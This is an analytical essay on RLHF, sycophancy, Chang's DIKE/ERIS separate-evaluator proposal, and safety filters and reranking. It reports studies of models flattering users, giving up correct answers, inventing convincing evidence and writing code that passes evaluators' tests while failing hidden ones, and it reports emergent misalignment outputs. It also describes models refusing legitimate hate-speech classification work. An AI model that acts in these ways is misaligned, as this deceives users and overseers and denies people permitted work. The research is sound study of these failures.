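Now suppose the raters are right 80 percent of the time on two thirds of the questions but only 20 percent of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is more persuasive. Each rater is still right 60 percent of the time overall. Adding more raters, however, can't raise the majority's accuracy above about two thirds. On the questions where the wrong answer is more persuasive, a large majority vote is almost always wrong, while a single rater would sometimes be right.

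A reward model has the same weakness. If 60 percent of raters prefer a wrong answer to the right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and more ratings only make that estimate more precise. With β at 0.1, a model that started out giving the two answers equally often would give the wrong one 98 percent of the time if training fully optimized its objective.

### A preference for agreement

The best-studied error that raters share is preferring answers that agree with the user, which can reward sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors,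 but the raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored an explained correction higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45 percent of the time. Five crowd workers, who could not look anything up, judged each pair. They mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

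Optimising for this reward had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly praised arguments that the user liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of those mistakes. Some of the sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

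Sycophancy often suppresses a correct answer that the model can still give. In the poem test, every model had already named the correct poet when asked directly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer small models, using only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly even after the options swapped places. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 32.8 percent of these correct answers in response to at least one wrong opinion from the user.

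### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

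They also trained a coding model of the same size. There were too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated how their evaluators checked code.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The arrows show the change from before to after RLHF.

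| Measure | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, the readers did worse than random guessing. Because most evaluators got worse in the same direction, a larger panel probably would not have solved the problem.

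After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. One passed only 26.8 percent of the full test set, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent but usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

The models did not become worse at the tasks, so this is not a loss of ability in Chang's sense. Training barely improved their performance, while people became worse at checking their answers. The programming result comes from simulated human checking, not from human ratings. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators much less often, which suggests that the fault was in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

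### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a similar problem reached the users of ChatGPT, then about 500 million people a week. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

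The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Results from OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the new version anyway, because users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because, like the new reward, it relied largely on whether users liked the answers, and users who like flattery would tend to approve of a sycophantic model.

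The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward. Nothing in its accounts suggests that the model lost knowledge. The company fixed the problem by returning to an earlier set of parameters, which it had also trained with reinforcement learning.

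### What SFT contributed

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured five aspects of behaviour before training, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO. It used four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Behaviour | Overall change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with stereotypes | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
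| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Fell by about a quarter | SFT |
| Failing to call a wrong action wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO, 40.3% with DPO | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Revealing private information | Rose by about 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Toxic language | Little change | Slight rise in SFT, reversed by PPO or DPO |

Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the rise in bias, but a habit of saying "yes" could equally explain the improvement in moral judgement. They asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements and whether each of 983 actions, all of them wrong, was wrong. A model that always said "yes" would get the worst possible score for bias and a perfect score for moral judgement. The early test of GPT-4 on prime numbers had the same flaw.

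The fall in truthfulness is harder to dismiss, since the models had to pick the correct answer from four or five options. SFT caused most of the fall, but the raters' preferences could still be responsible, because the SFT examples were the answers raters had preferred.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three newer open models: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. Preference training (DPO or a related method) increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic after SFT as in their final versions.

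The base models gave up correct answers in 59 to 78 percent of cases, and SFT reduced this. But SFT increased agreement with users' opinions, from about 72 percent to between 80 and 92 percent. This is strong evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about where the sycophancy first came from, because SFT examples written by earlier chatbots could pass on habits that those chatbots had learned from human ratings.

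### When optimisation makes sycophancy worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) help explain these mixed results in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They proved that preference training increases agreement with a false belief when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the model initially agrees 30 percent of the time. If every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction, and β is 0.25, the ideal policy agrees 76 percent of the time. If corrections score half a point more, it agrees only about 5 percent of the time. A model that initially assigns a high probability to correcting the user changes less. The same reward for agreement would raise its rate of agreement from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

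Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

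A biased judge can therefore cause sycophancy even when the generating model's parameters stay the same.

### Better raters, checkable answers and corrected rewards

A defender of parameter training can reply that all these failures come from bad rewards, which developers can improve. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that more preference data can't remove sycophancy, because a comparison doesn't show whether the rater chose an answer for being better or for being more agreeable. That is right about the quantity of data, but how developers collect it also matters.

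Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how much answers in three public datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which used raters from five countries. Raters often preferred the more agreeable answer when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

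Shapira and colleagues suspect that people are worse at judging answers to their own questions, because they may believe a mistake the question contains. Chatbot Arena's large gap fits this idea, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on them to see what effect the gap has.

AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria for 20 values. The models agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, even though the researchers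 had chosen values likely to produce it.

Rewarding answers that pass an automatic check avoids the raters' mistakes where a good check exists. A weak check can still reward wrong answers. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, passing two simple tests was easier than writing a correct program. Training on checkable problems also doesn't teach a model to avoid flattering users. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8 percent of the time after preference training and 93.5 percent after a further stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

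Developers could instead correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement with false claims that stops training from making sycophancy worse. In the example with 30 percent agreement, the penalty is half a point, which cancels the reward for agreeing. The rate stays at 30 percent, so the existing sycophancy remains. The penalty requires software that can recognise false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model might learn to exploit that software's mistakes. The researchers have not yet tested the penalty in training.

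Another common fix is to retrain the reward model on the model's latest answers so that it learns to recognise new tricks. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can reinforce the reward model's errors, because the model concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates. The paper proposes adding a penalty based on how retraining on an answer would shift the reward model. This produced better-aligned answers than standard repeated RLHF in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

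### Sycophancy in leading models

None of these remedies has solved the problem. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, write that no training fix has yet been established. They used a simulated user to pressure eight widely used models over five messages. The models tended to give in, or to become cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models released up to September 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, on people's personal decisions. Every model gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it, though sycophancy did not trend upwards over time.

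However, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five companies, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. The lowest rate shows that a model with extensive post-training can almost entirely avoid this failure on at least one demanding test, though we can't tell from this comparison which part of its training was responsible.

Some of the remaining sycophancy depends on information about the user in the prompt. Adding a one-paragraph user profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models without changing any parameters. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

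## The three-branch proposal for a separate ethical evaluator

Most remedies for sycophancy try to improve the reward. Chang instead proposes taking ethical judgement out of the generating model's training and giving it to two other components, in an arrangement modelled on the separation of powers. A language model is the executive and produces text. DIKE, named after the Greek goddess of justice, is the legislature and sets ethical limits. ERIS, named after the goddess of discord, is the judiciary and challenges DIKE's decisions from the perspective of a particular culture or situation. If the two deadlock, human moderators decide.

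In Chang's 2025 paper, the three components have separate architectures and parameters, and an administrator can set different limits for different countries or topics.

### From a text to an emotion profile

DIKE judges a text by the emotions in it. The idea comes from psychological theories that people act on their emotions, so regulating an emotion also regulates the behaviour. Chang arranges emotions on seven scales, each with seven steps from −1 to +1. One runs from rage through anger, annoyance, tolerance, composure and peace to tranquillity.

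DIKE learns which emotions go with which way of writing in four steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites each document in a collection at seven levels. For love letters, these run from despair to joy.
2. GPT-4 lists the strongest emotions in each rewritten version.
3. The system counts how often each emotion occurs at each level, and these counts form the level's profile.
4. A new text is then matched to the level whose profile is most like its own mix of emotions.

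A guardrail is a range of acceptable levels. In Chang's example, it covers levels 4 to 7, from neutral to the most positive. If a text is at level 2, DIKE proposes changes to the text's emotions that would bring it into the range.

### The debate

ERIS reviews the proposal before anyone changes the text. DIKE and ERIS split the question into subtopics, and then DIKE defends the decision while ERIS attacks it. Each prompt includes a "contentiousness" level, which sets how combative the reply should be. According to Chang's booklet, GPT-4 uses phrases like "unacceptable risks" at 0.9, gives equal weight to both sides at 0.5, and is entirely supportive at 0.

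The debate opens at 90 percent. The program divides this level by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals, so the first round is at 75 percent, the second at 62.5, and the twelfth at just over 10. The next division gives about 8 percent, which ends the loop, and both sides make closing remarks. One decision therefore takes 28 passages of argument. Chang's conference slides multiply the level by 0.8 instead, which gives ten rounds unless a separate cap stops the debate earlier.

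This schedule is fixed in advance, so the tone softens whether or not either side has answered the other's objections. A friendly ending is therefore weak evidence that the two sides have reached the right decision. The paper's algorithm also ends with two lists of arguments and no rule for turning them into a verdict. The slides add a step that weighs the arguments and report that 5 percent of cases went to humans, but they don't describe those cases.

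One example in the slides shows the purpose of ERIS. A user writes that it is normal for men to greet friends and colleagues with a kiss on both cheeks. DIKE flags this as inappropriate because it "promotes non-heteronormative behavior". ERIS adds the context that the user is in France, where this is an ordinary greeting, and the sentence passes with a note about the culture. ERIS corrected a bad ruling, but only because it had the user's location, even though the sentence was harmless regardless of location.

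### The rewrite

Chang's main example is a complaint about immigrants. DIKE finds fear, hate and pride in it and moves the text towards calm, acceptance and tolerance. (Pride is an odd entry, since an appendix to the paper says that the framework leaves out complex emotions and uses pride as an example of one.)

| Original | Rewrite | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| "flooding into our country by the thousands every day" | "experiencing increased immigration" | Drops the daily rate |
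| "stealing jobs from hardworking citizens" | "affects our job market and communities in complex ways" | Replaces a claim of harm with a vaguer one |
| "more than 500,000 entered illegally" | "more than 500,000 people entering without documentation" | Keeps the number, softens the legal point |
| No equivalent | "both challenges and opportunities for all residents" | Adds a claim |

Some of this is an improvement. Half a million people a year is about 1,400 a day, so "thousands every day" was probably an exaggeration. But the person who wrote the complaint thinks that immigration takes jobs from citizens, and the rewrite has them say that it also brings opportunities. The slides list 95 percent factual accuracy for the rewrite and an 87 percent reduction in "emotional toxicity", but not how anyone measured either.

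### What the experiments tested

Chang planned to test the framework on hate speech, but GPT-4 and Google's Gemini consistently refused to process the data. Chang used love letters instead, reasoning that lessons about love would carry over to the opposite sentiments.

GPT-4 rewrote 54 long letters at the different levels, and Chang added twelve well-known love poems to the collection. When GPT-4 only named the emotions it associated with each level, it paired despair with negative emotions and joy with positive ones. The rewritten letters were more mixed, and the despairing ones often also contained love and happiness. Chang treats this as a surprising finding about emotion, but the love and happiness may only be left over from the original love letters.

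For the main test, Chang set aside 24 letters. GPT-4, Gemini and five university students rated them, and the averages served as the correct labels. DIKE's classifications were 11.3 percentage points more accurate than those of GPT-4 prompted without examples, a difference of about three letters. The instructions to the students mention only 12 letters, so they may have rated half of the set.

GPT-4 produced DIKE's training texts, supplied some of the labels and served as the baseline. Its role in the labelling should have helped the baseline, so it doesn't explain DIKE's lead. Chang also credits DIKE for spreading its answers more evenly over the seven levels, with an entropy of 2.13 against GPT-4's 1.80, but higher entropy isn't better in itself, since random guessing would score about 2.81.

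The paper reports no measurement that answers its third question, whether an opposing model can keep the system from censoring too much. In the 2024 version, Chang says there was no separate experiment on correcting texts because the letters had already shown that language models can rewrite. The later paper illustrates this with two rewrites of Wordsworth's poem "To My Sister". In the original, a redbreast sings from a tall larch on the first mild day of March. In the version written to express despair, the day is dim, the bird mourns and the larch is dying. GPT-4 can evidently change a poem's mood on request, but neither rewrite corrects a harmful text, and the despairing one also changes what happens in the poem.

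The version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning keeps the same three branches, and Chang's abstract gives no figures. The slides list a dataset of 9,700 letters but no larger classification test. In a summary for general readers, Chang writes that the system helps the AI "develop good habits from the start" instead of fixing mistakes afterwards. That description fits training a model better than it fits this design, which leaves the generator unchanged and corrects finished text.

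None of these tests compares a generator's abilities under DIKE and ERIS supervision with its abilities after RLHF. GPT-4 and Gemini had also already had preference training, so the experiments did not include the kind of model the argument requires, one without such training.

The refusals are the most interesting evidence in the paper. Classifying hate speech is useful work that both models could almost certainly do, and their safety training presumably stopped them. This supports a milder version of Chang's complaint, that the training suppresses abilities rather than making models forget them. The refusals are also a practical problem for the design, because a DIKE built on such models can't examine the texts it most needs to judge.

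### Later tests of an outside judge

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) later tested a different external evaluator, a judge that checks a model's reasoning instead of its ethics. The judge reads the model's answer and reasoning but has no answer key. It checks that the required parts are there, that they don't contradict each other and that the conclusion follows from them. If the user has pressed an opinion, it also checks that the answer rests on more than that opinion. When an answer fails, the model tries again with the judge's criticism and an instruction to be more sceptical, up to a limit of five attempts.

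Chang (2025), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, reports the clearest result. On 100 mathematics problems with false hints, GPT-5.1 adopted the hint 11.4 percent of the time on its own and never with the outside control. With the control, it accepted 88 percent of valid hints. There is no figure for how many it accepted without the control, so it is unclear whether the control caused the model to reject the other 12 percent.

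The paper's explanation is that the model knew the right answer but failed to give it. The numbers are confusing because the paper also uses 11.4 percent for the share of sycophantic failures in which the reasoning had reached the correct answer. If that second figure is right, the reasoning was wrong or incomplete in most of the failures, and the paper's explanation fits only a few of them.

The causal tests show more clearly what an outside judge can and can't recover. GPT-5.2 avoided a definite verdict on 92 percent of a set of counterfactual questions, but did so less often under the audit. GPT-3.5 didn't benefit, because it couldn't produce a coherent argument however often it tried. Chang calls the method "a diagnostic tool, not a capability injector", which seems right. A model that reasons wrongly but consistently also passes the check.

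This is decent evidence that an outside component can restore suppressed abilities without retraining. It shows little about DIKE and ERIS, which were not used, and all the models had been through preference training. Chang also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60 percent of valid claims about simple associations, and links this to safety tuning, but the link is a guess without a comparison to the same model before that tuning.

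### Does separation protect abilities?

The fourth premise is that keeping ethics in separate components avoids the loss of ability. It depends on the generator, the evaluator and the rewrite, each of which raises a different difficulty.

If the generator is GPT-4, OpenAI has already applied RLHF to it, so leaving it unchanged preserves any damage. If the generator is a base model, it follows instructions poorly. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

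Chang's best reply is that a prompt can do much of this work. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues gave base models a short instruction and three sample answers, and they matched or beat some fine-tuned versions, including Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model. This reply is good for the everyday questions of 2023 but much less convincing for models that work on a task for hours, since much of that skill comes from later training. Chang could also allow training in following instructions and keep only ethics in the separate evaluator. But that would still change the generator's parameters, and in Thede and colleagues' comparison, training on example answers did more damage than training on preferences.

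The evaluator needs knowledge too, because an emotion profile measures tone, and tone is a poor guide to harm. A guardrail that starts at neutral would pass calm instructions for poisoning somebody and reject a furious letter about a real injustice. In the case of the dying grandmother, advice to tell her and advice to first find out how much she wants to know could be equally gentle. To choose between them, DIKE and ERIS would need some information about what dying patients want, what doctors must disclose and how this family makes decisions.

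So the evaluator has to be a capable language model, and its developers would very likely train it on human preferences. Chang partly accepts this. According to the booklet's tenth aphorism, two weak reasoners "do not yield strength" and may make each other's limitations worse. The evaluator and the generator may also share blind spots if they come from the same developer or are the same model with different prompts.

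The best argument for the design, or at least for its structure, is that separation contains the damage. If training makes the evaluator worse at French, the generator's French is unharmed. A developer can inspect the evaluator, replace it or buy one from another company without changing the generator. But separation doesn't help a user whose correct answer the evaluator blocks.

Content is most at risk in the rewrite. DIKE is supposed to change the emotion and keep the facts, but in the immigration example the emotion was part of the claim. "Stealing" implies that the jobs belonged to citizens, and no calm synonym has the same meaning. Chang can answer that a rewrite is at least visible. A developer can store the original next to the new version, show users both and undo a bad change, whereas a change to a model's parameters leaves no such record for each answer. Sending the objection back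 to the generator, as the causal audit does, might also preserve the original point. Both measures would help if the system actually shows people what it changed.

### How far ethics and ability come apart

Ethical evaluation is easy to separate from generation for some tasks. Whether 19,997 is prime has nothing to do with ethics, so an evaluator can leave the answer alone. The separation is harder for advice to a family, because being considerate is part of what makes the advice good. A generator that doesn't account for what a grandmother in the family wants is worse at the task, and an evaluator can only fix this by writing the better answer itself.

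A 2025 experiment suggests that conduct and ability are also mixed together inside the network. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose sample answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The training data didn't discuss ethics. Yet on a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included statements that AI should enslave humans.

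Chang could read this as a warning about changing parameters. Narrow training altered behaviour that nobody had meant to change, and not retraining the generator avoids that risk. The training was SFT, not RLHF, but both change shared parameters.

A control experiment weakens that reading. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. Both copies learned to write insecure code, so the broader misalignment must have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not just on the change in parameters.

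This favours the opposite conclusion, that a model's conduct is not a separate layer a developer can leave blank. Any generator that writes as an assistant has picked up some character from its training, and if nobody shapes that character deliberately, the evaluator has to handle whatever is there. The evaluator is open to the same problem, since narrow training on ethical rulings could change it in unexpected ways. None of this shows that RLHF preserves knowledge, because the experiment was about conduct.

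### Why two companies train values in

Anthropic and OpenAI both put values into the generator. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) that the document plays "a crucial role" in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training. Chang's design has much the same parts (principles, a critic and a rewrite), but Anthropic uses the results to update the model's parameters.

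Anthropic's stated reason, which a spokesperson gave to Fortune, is that models need to "understand why" the company wants certain behaviour so that they can apply broad principles in new situations instead of following rules mechanically. The constitution gives an example of how a rule can misfire. If Claude were trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Betley and colleagues found the same kind of spread from narrow training to broader behaviour.

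The constitution also discusses a model that has no values of its own and only conforms to an outside source. It grants that such a model might be less likely to resist human control. The concern is that if the model stopped conforming, it would have no other ethics to fall back on. The same concern applies to a generator whose only ethics is in DIKE, because it would have none if DIKE failed or was bypassed.

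OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the company's reason for training such rules into its models. They argue that a model that learns only from labelled examples has to guess the standard behind them. They therefore taught models the text of the safety rules and trained them to reason about it before answering. They report that these models were harder to trick into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

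Most of these are arguments rather than empirical results, and both companies have an interest in defending how they build their products. Chang can fairly object that generalisation makes trained values hard to predict, whereas an administrator can read a written guardrail and change it quickly. But someone or something still has to interpret the guardrail in new situations. To do that well, ERIS would need the judgement that the companies are trying to train into their models, so the values would end up in a set of parameters anyway.

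Neither company relies on trained values alone. Anthropic's constitution keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases and generally puts human oversight ahead of the model's own ethics, because training may have left those ethics flawed. Chang wants checks and balances for a similar reason.

Some critics of RLHF also reject a separate evaluator. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) compares RLHF to keeping order in a city with only police, and objects that it combines people's conflicting preferences into a compromise that may satisfy no one. This resembles Chang's criticism, but Chai wants good behaviour to come from competition for resources among a system's internal modules. Chai argues that such a system needs no outside "ethics module", just as a working society needs no morality department. Chai bases this argument on an analogy with economics rather than on a trained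 system.

Chai's more practical point is that the more steps an AI system takes on its own, the smaller the share that anyone can supervise. Chai makes this point about human feedback, but it applies more strongly to a debate of 28 passages over a single text. An agent that takes a thousand actions in an afternoon would need either a check that takes much less work or enough judgement of its own that most actions don't need checking.

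## Filters, reranking and guided generation

Outside evaluators simpler than DIKE and ERIS offer a better test of Chang's fourth premise, because researchers have measured their drawbacks and, in a few cases, compared them with training on the same preferences. A filter blocks a request or an answer. Reranking picks one of several finished answers, guided generation influences each word as the model writes, and a corrector rewrites the model's answer.

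### Filters

Llama Guard, an early filter that Meta released in December 2023, is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label a request or an answer "safe" or "unsafe" and give the category of any harm. The prompt lists the categories, so a developer can edit them without retraining the filter. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a newer filter that also returns a verdict and a category. Its developers created the training examples from a much more detailed set of rules than Llama Guard's, and paired forbidden content with similar but harmless content to teach the filter to tell the two apart.

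Anthropic has published data on the drawbacks of such filters on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer midway. They trained both classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

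An early version of the filters refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then expanded the rules on harmless content and adjusted the thresholds. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, the model refused over 95 percent of attempts to obtain forbidden information with the filters and 14 percent without them. Mistaken refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would lose more useful answers than the average user.

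*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation. Its system first uses a probe, a very small classifier that runs on the numbers the guarded model already computes while writing. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, which classifies the answer together with the request. The table gives each design's extra computation as a percentage of the older design's.

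| Design | Extra computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025. But the older design's rate was 0.073 percent in their own tests, so the new design accounts for little of the improvement. The new design does save computation. If the older design still added about 24 percent to the computation needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1 percent.

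These filters lose only one exchange in 2,000, but Anthropic applies them to models that have already had preference training, and only for a narrow range of dangerous topics. A filter also can't choose the best of several harmless answers, which is what the question about the dying grandmother requires.

### Reranking

A system can use a reward model to score harmless answers and choose among them, without training the model that writes them. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if people's preferences change, the developer only has to update the reward model. However, the model has to write n answers for every one the user sees, whereas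 RLHF needs extra computation only during training.

In the earlier example, the SFT model gives answers A (tell her), B (first find out how much she wants to know) and C (leave it to the family) probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the reward model scores B highest. With 16 samples, the user sees B unless all 16 are A or C, which happens about 0.3 percent of the time. B's probability therefore rises from 30 to 99.7 percent without any change to the parameters. The ideal RLHF policy with β at 0.25 gave B 96 percent, so reranking narrows the answers more than RLHF does in this example.

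The KL divergence between the reranked answers and the original model's answers is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.84 for n = 16. To see where this comes from, let u be the probability that a randomly sampled answer scores lower than a given one. For that answer to win, the other n − 1 samples must all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives the formula.

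Beirami and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had often treated it as exact. The formula's derivation assumes that no two answers tie. In the grandmother example, where the model has only three possible answers, the actual divergence is about 1.18. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected answer beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94 percent for n = 16.

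*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that best-of-n reranking gives essentially the policy RLHF would learn from a transformed version of the reward. This is because the factor above, n · u^(n−1), equals n · exp((n − 1) · log u), which has the same form as the ideal RLHF solution, with log u as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as β. Sampling more answers therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

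### Guided generation

Guided generation tries to get a similar result without writing and discarding whole answers. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal and colleagues trained a separate scorer to look at an unfinished answer and predict the reward of the finished one. The system then adjusts the probability of each possible next token:

new probability ∝ model's probability · exp(λ · predicted reward)

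The developer sets λ, which controls how strongly the scorer influences the text. In another version, the model writes several short continuations, the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and the model continues from there.

Proxy-tuning replaces the scorer with two small models, one before and one after post-training. Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), with this rule for the next token:

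new probability ∝ large model's probability · (small trained model's probability / small untrained model's probability)

Suppose the large model gives the word "However" a probability of 20 percent, the small trained model gives it 30 percent and the small untrained one 10 percent. The ratio of trained to untrained probability is 3 for "However" and 0.78 for everything else. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling them to add up to 100 percent gives "However" about 49 percent. If training didn't change the small model's probabilities for the possible names of a poet, all the ratios are 1 and the large model's probabilities stay the same. But if training made the small model more confident in the wrong poet, the wrong name also becomes more likely in the combined output.

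Liu and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models to guide the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. Averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, this closed 88 percent of the gap between the base model and Meta's own chat version. On TruthfulQA, the guided models were more truthful than directly trained ones, and Liu and colleagues suggest that guidance may preserve more of the large model's factual knowledge. That fits Chang's argument, though direct training still gave better results overall. The two small models add roughly a fifth to the computation for each token. Meta had trained one of them, a chat model, with RLHF, so the method still depends on preference training even though it doesn't apply it to the large model.

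A developer can also combine a base model with its post-trained version. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) proposes one such method, BACo, which draws on both models during generation and lets the developer trade variety against quality. This could recover some of the variety that post-training suppresses, without retraining either model.

### Correctors and moral scorers

Aligner is the closest of these systems to the rewriting step in Chang's design. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained it on questions, answers and improved versions of those answers, so it learned to copy good answers and rewrite bad ones. A developer can attach the same trained Aligner to many models.

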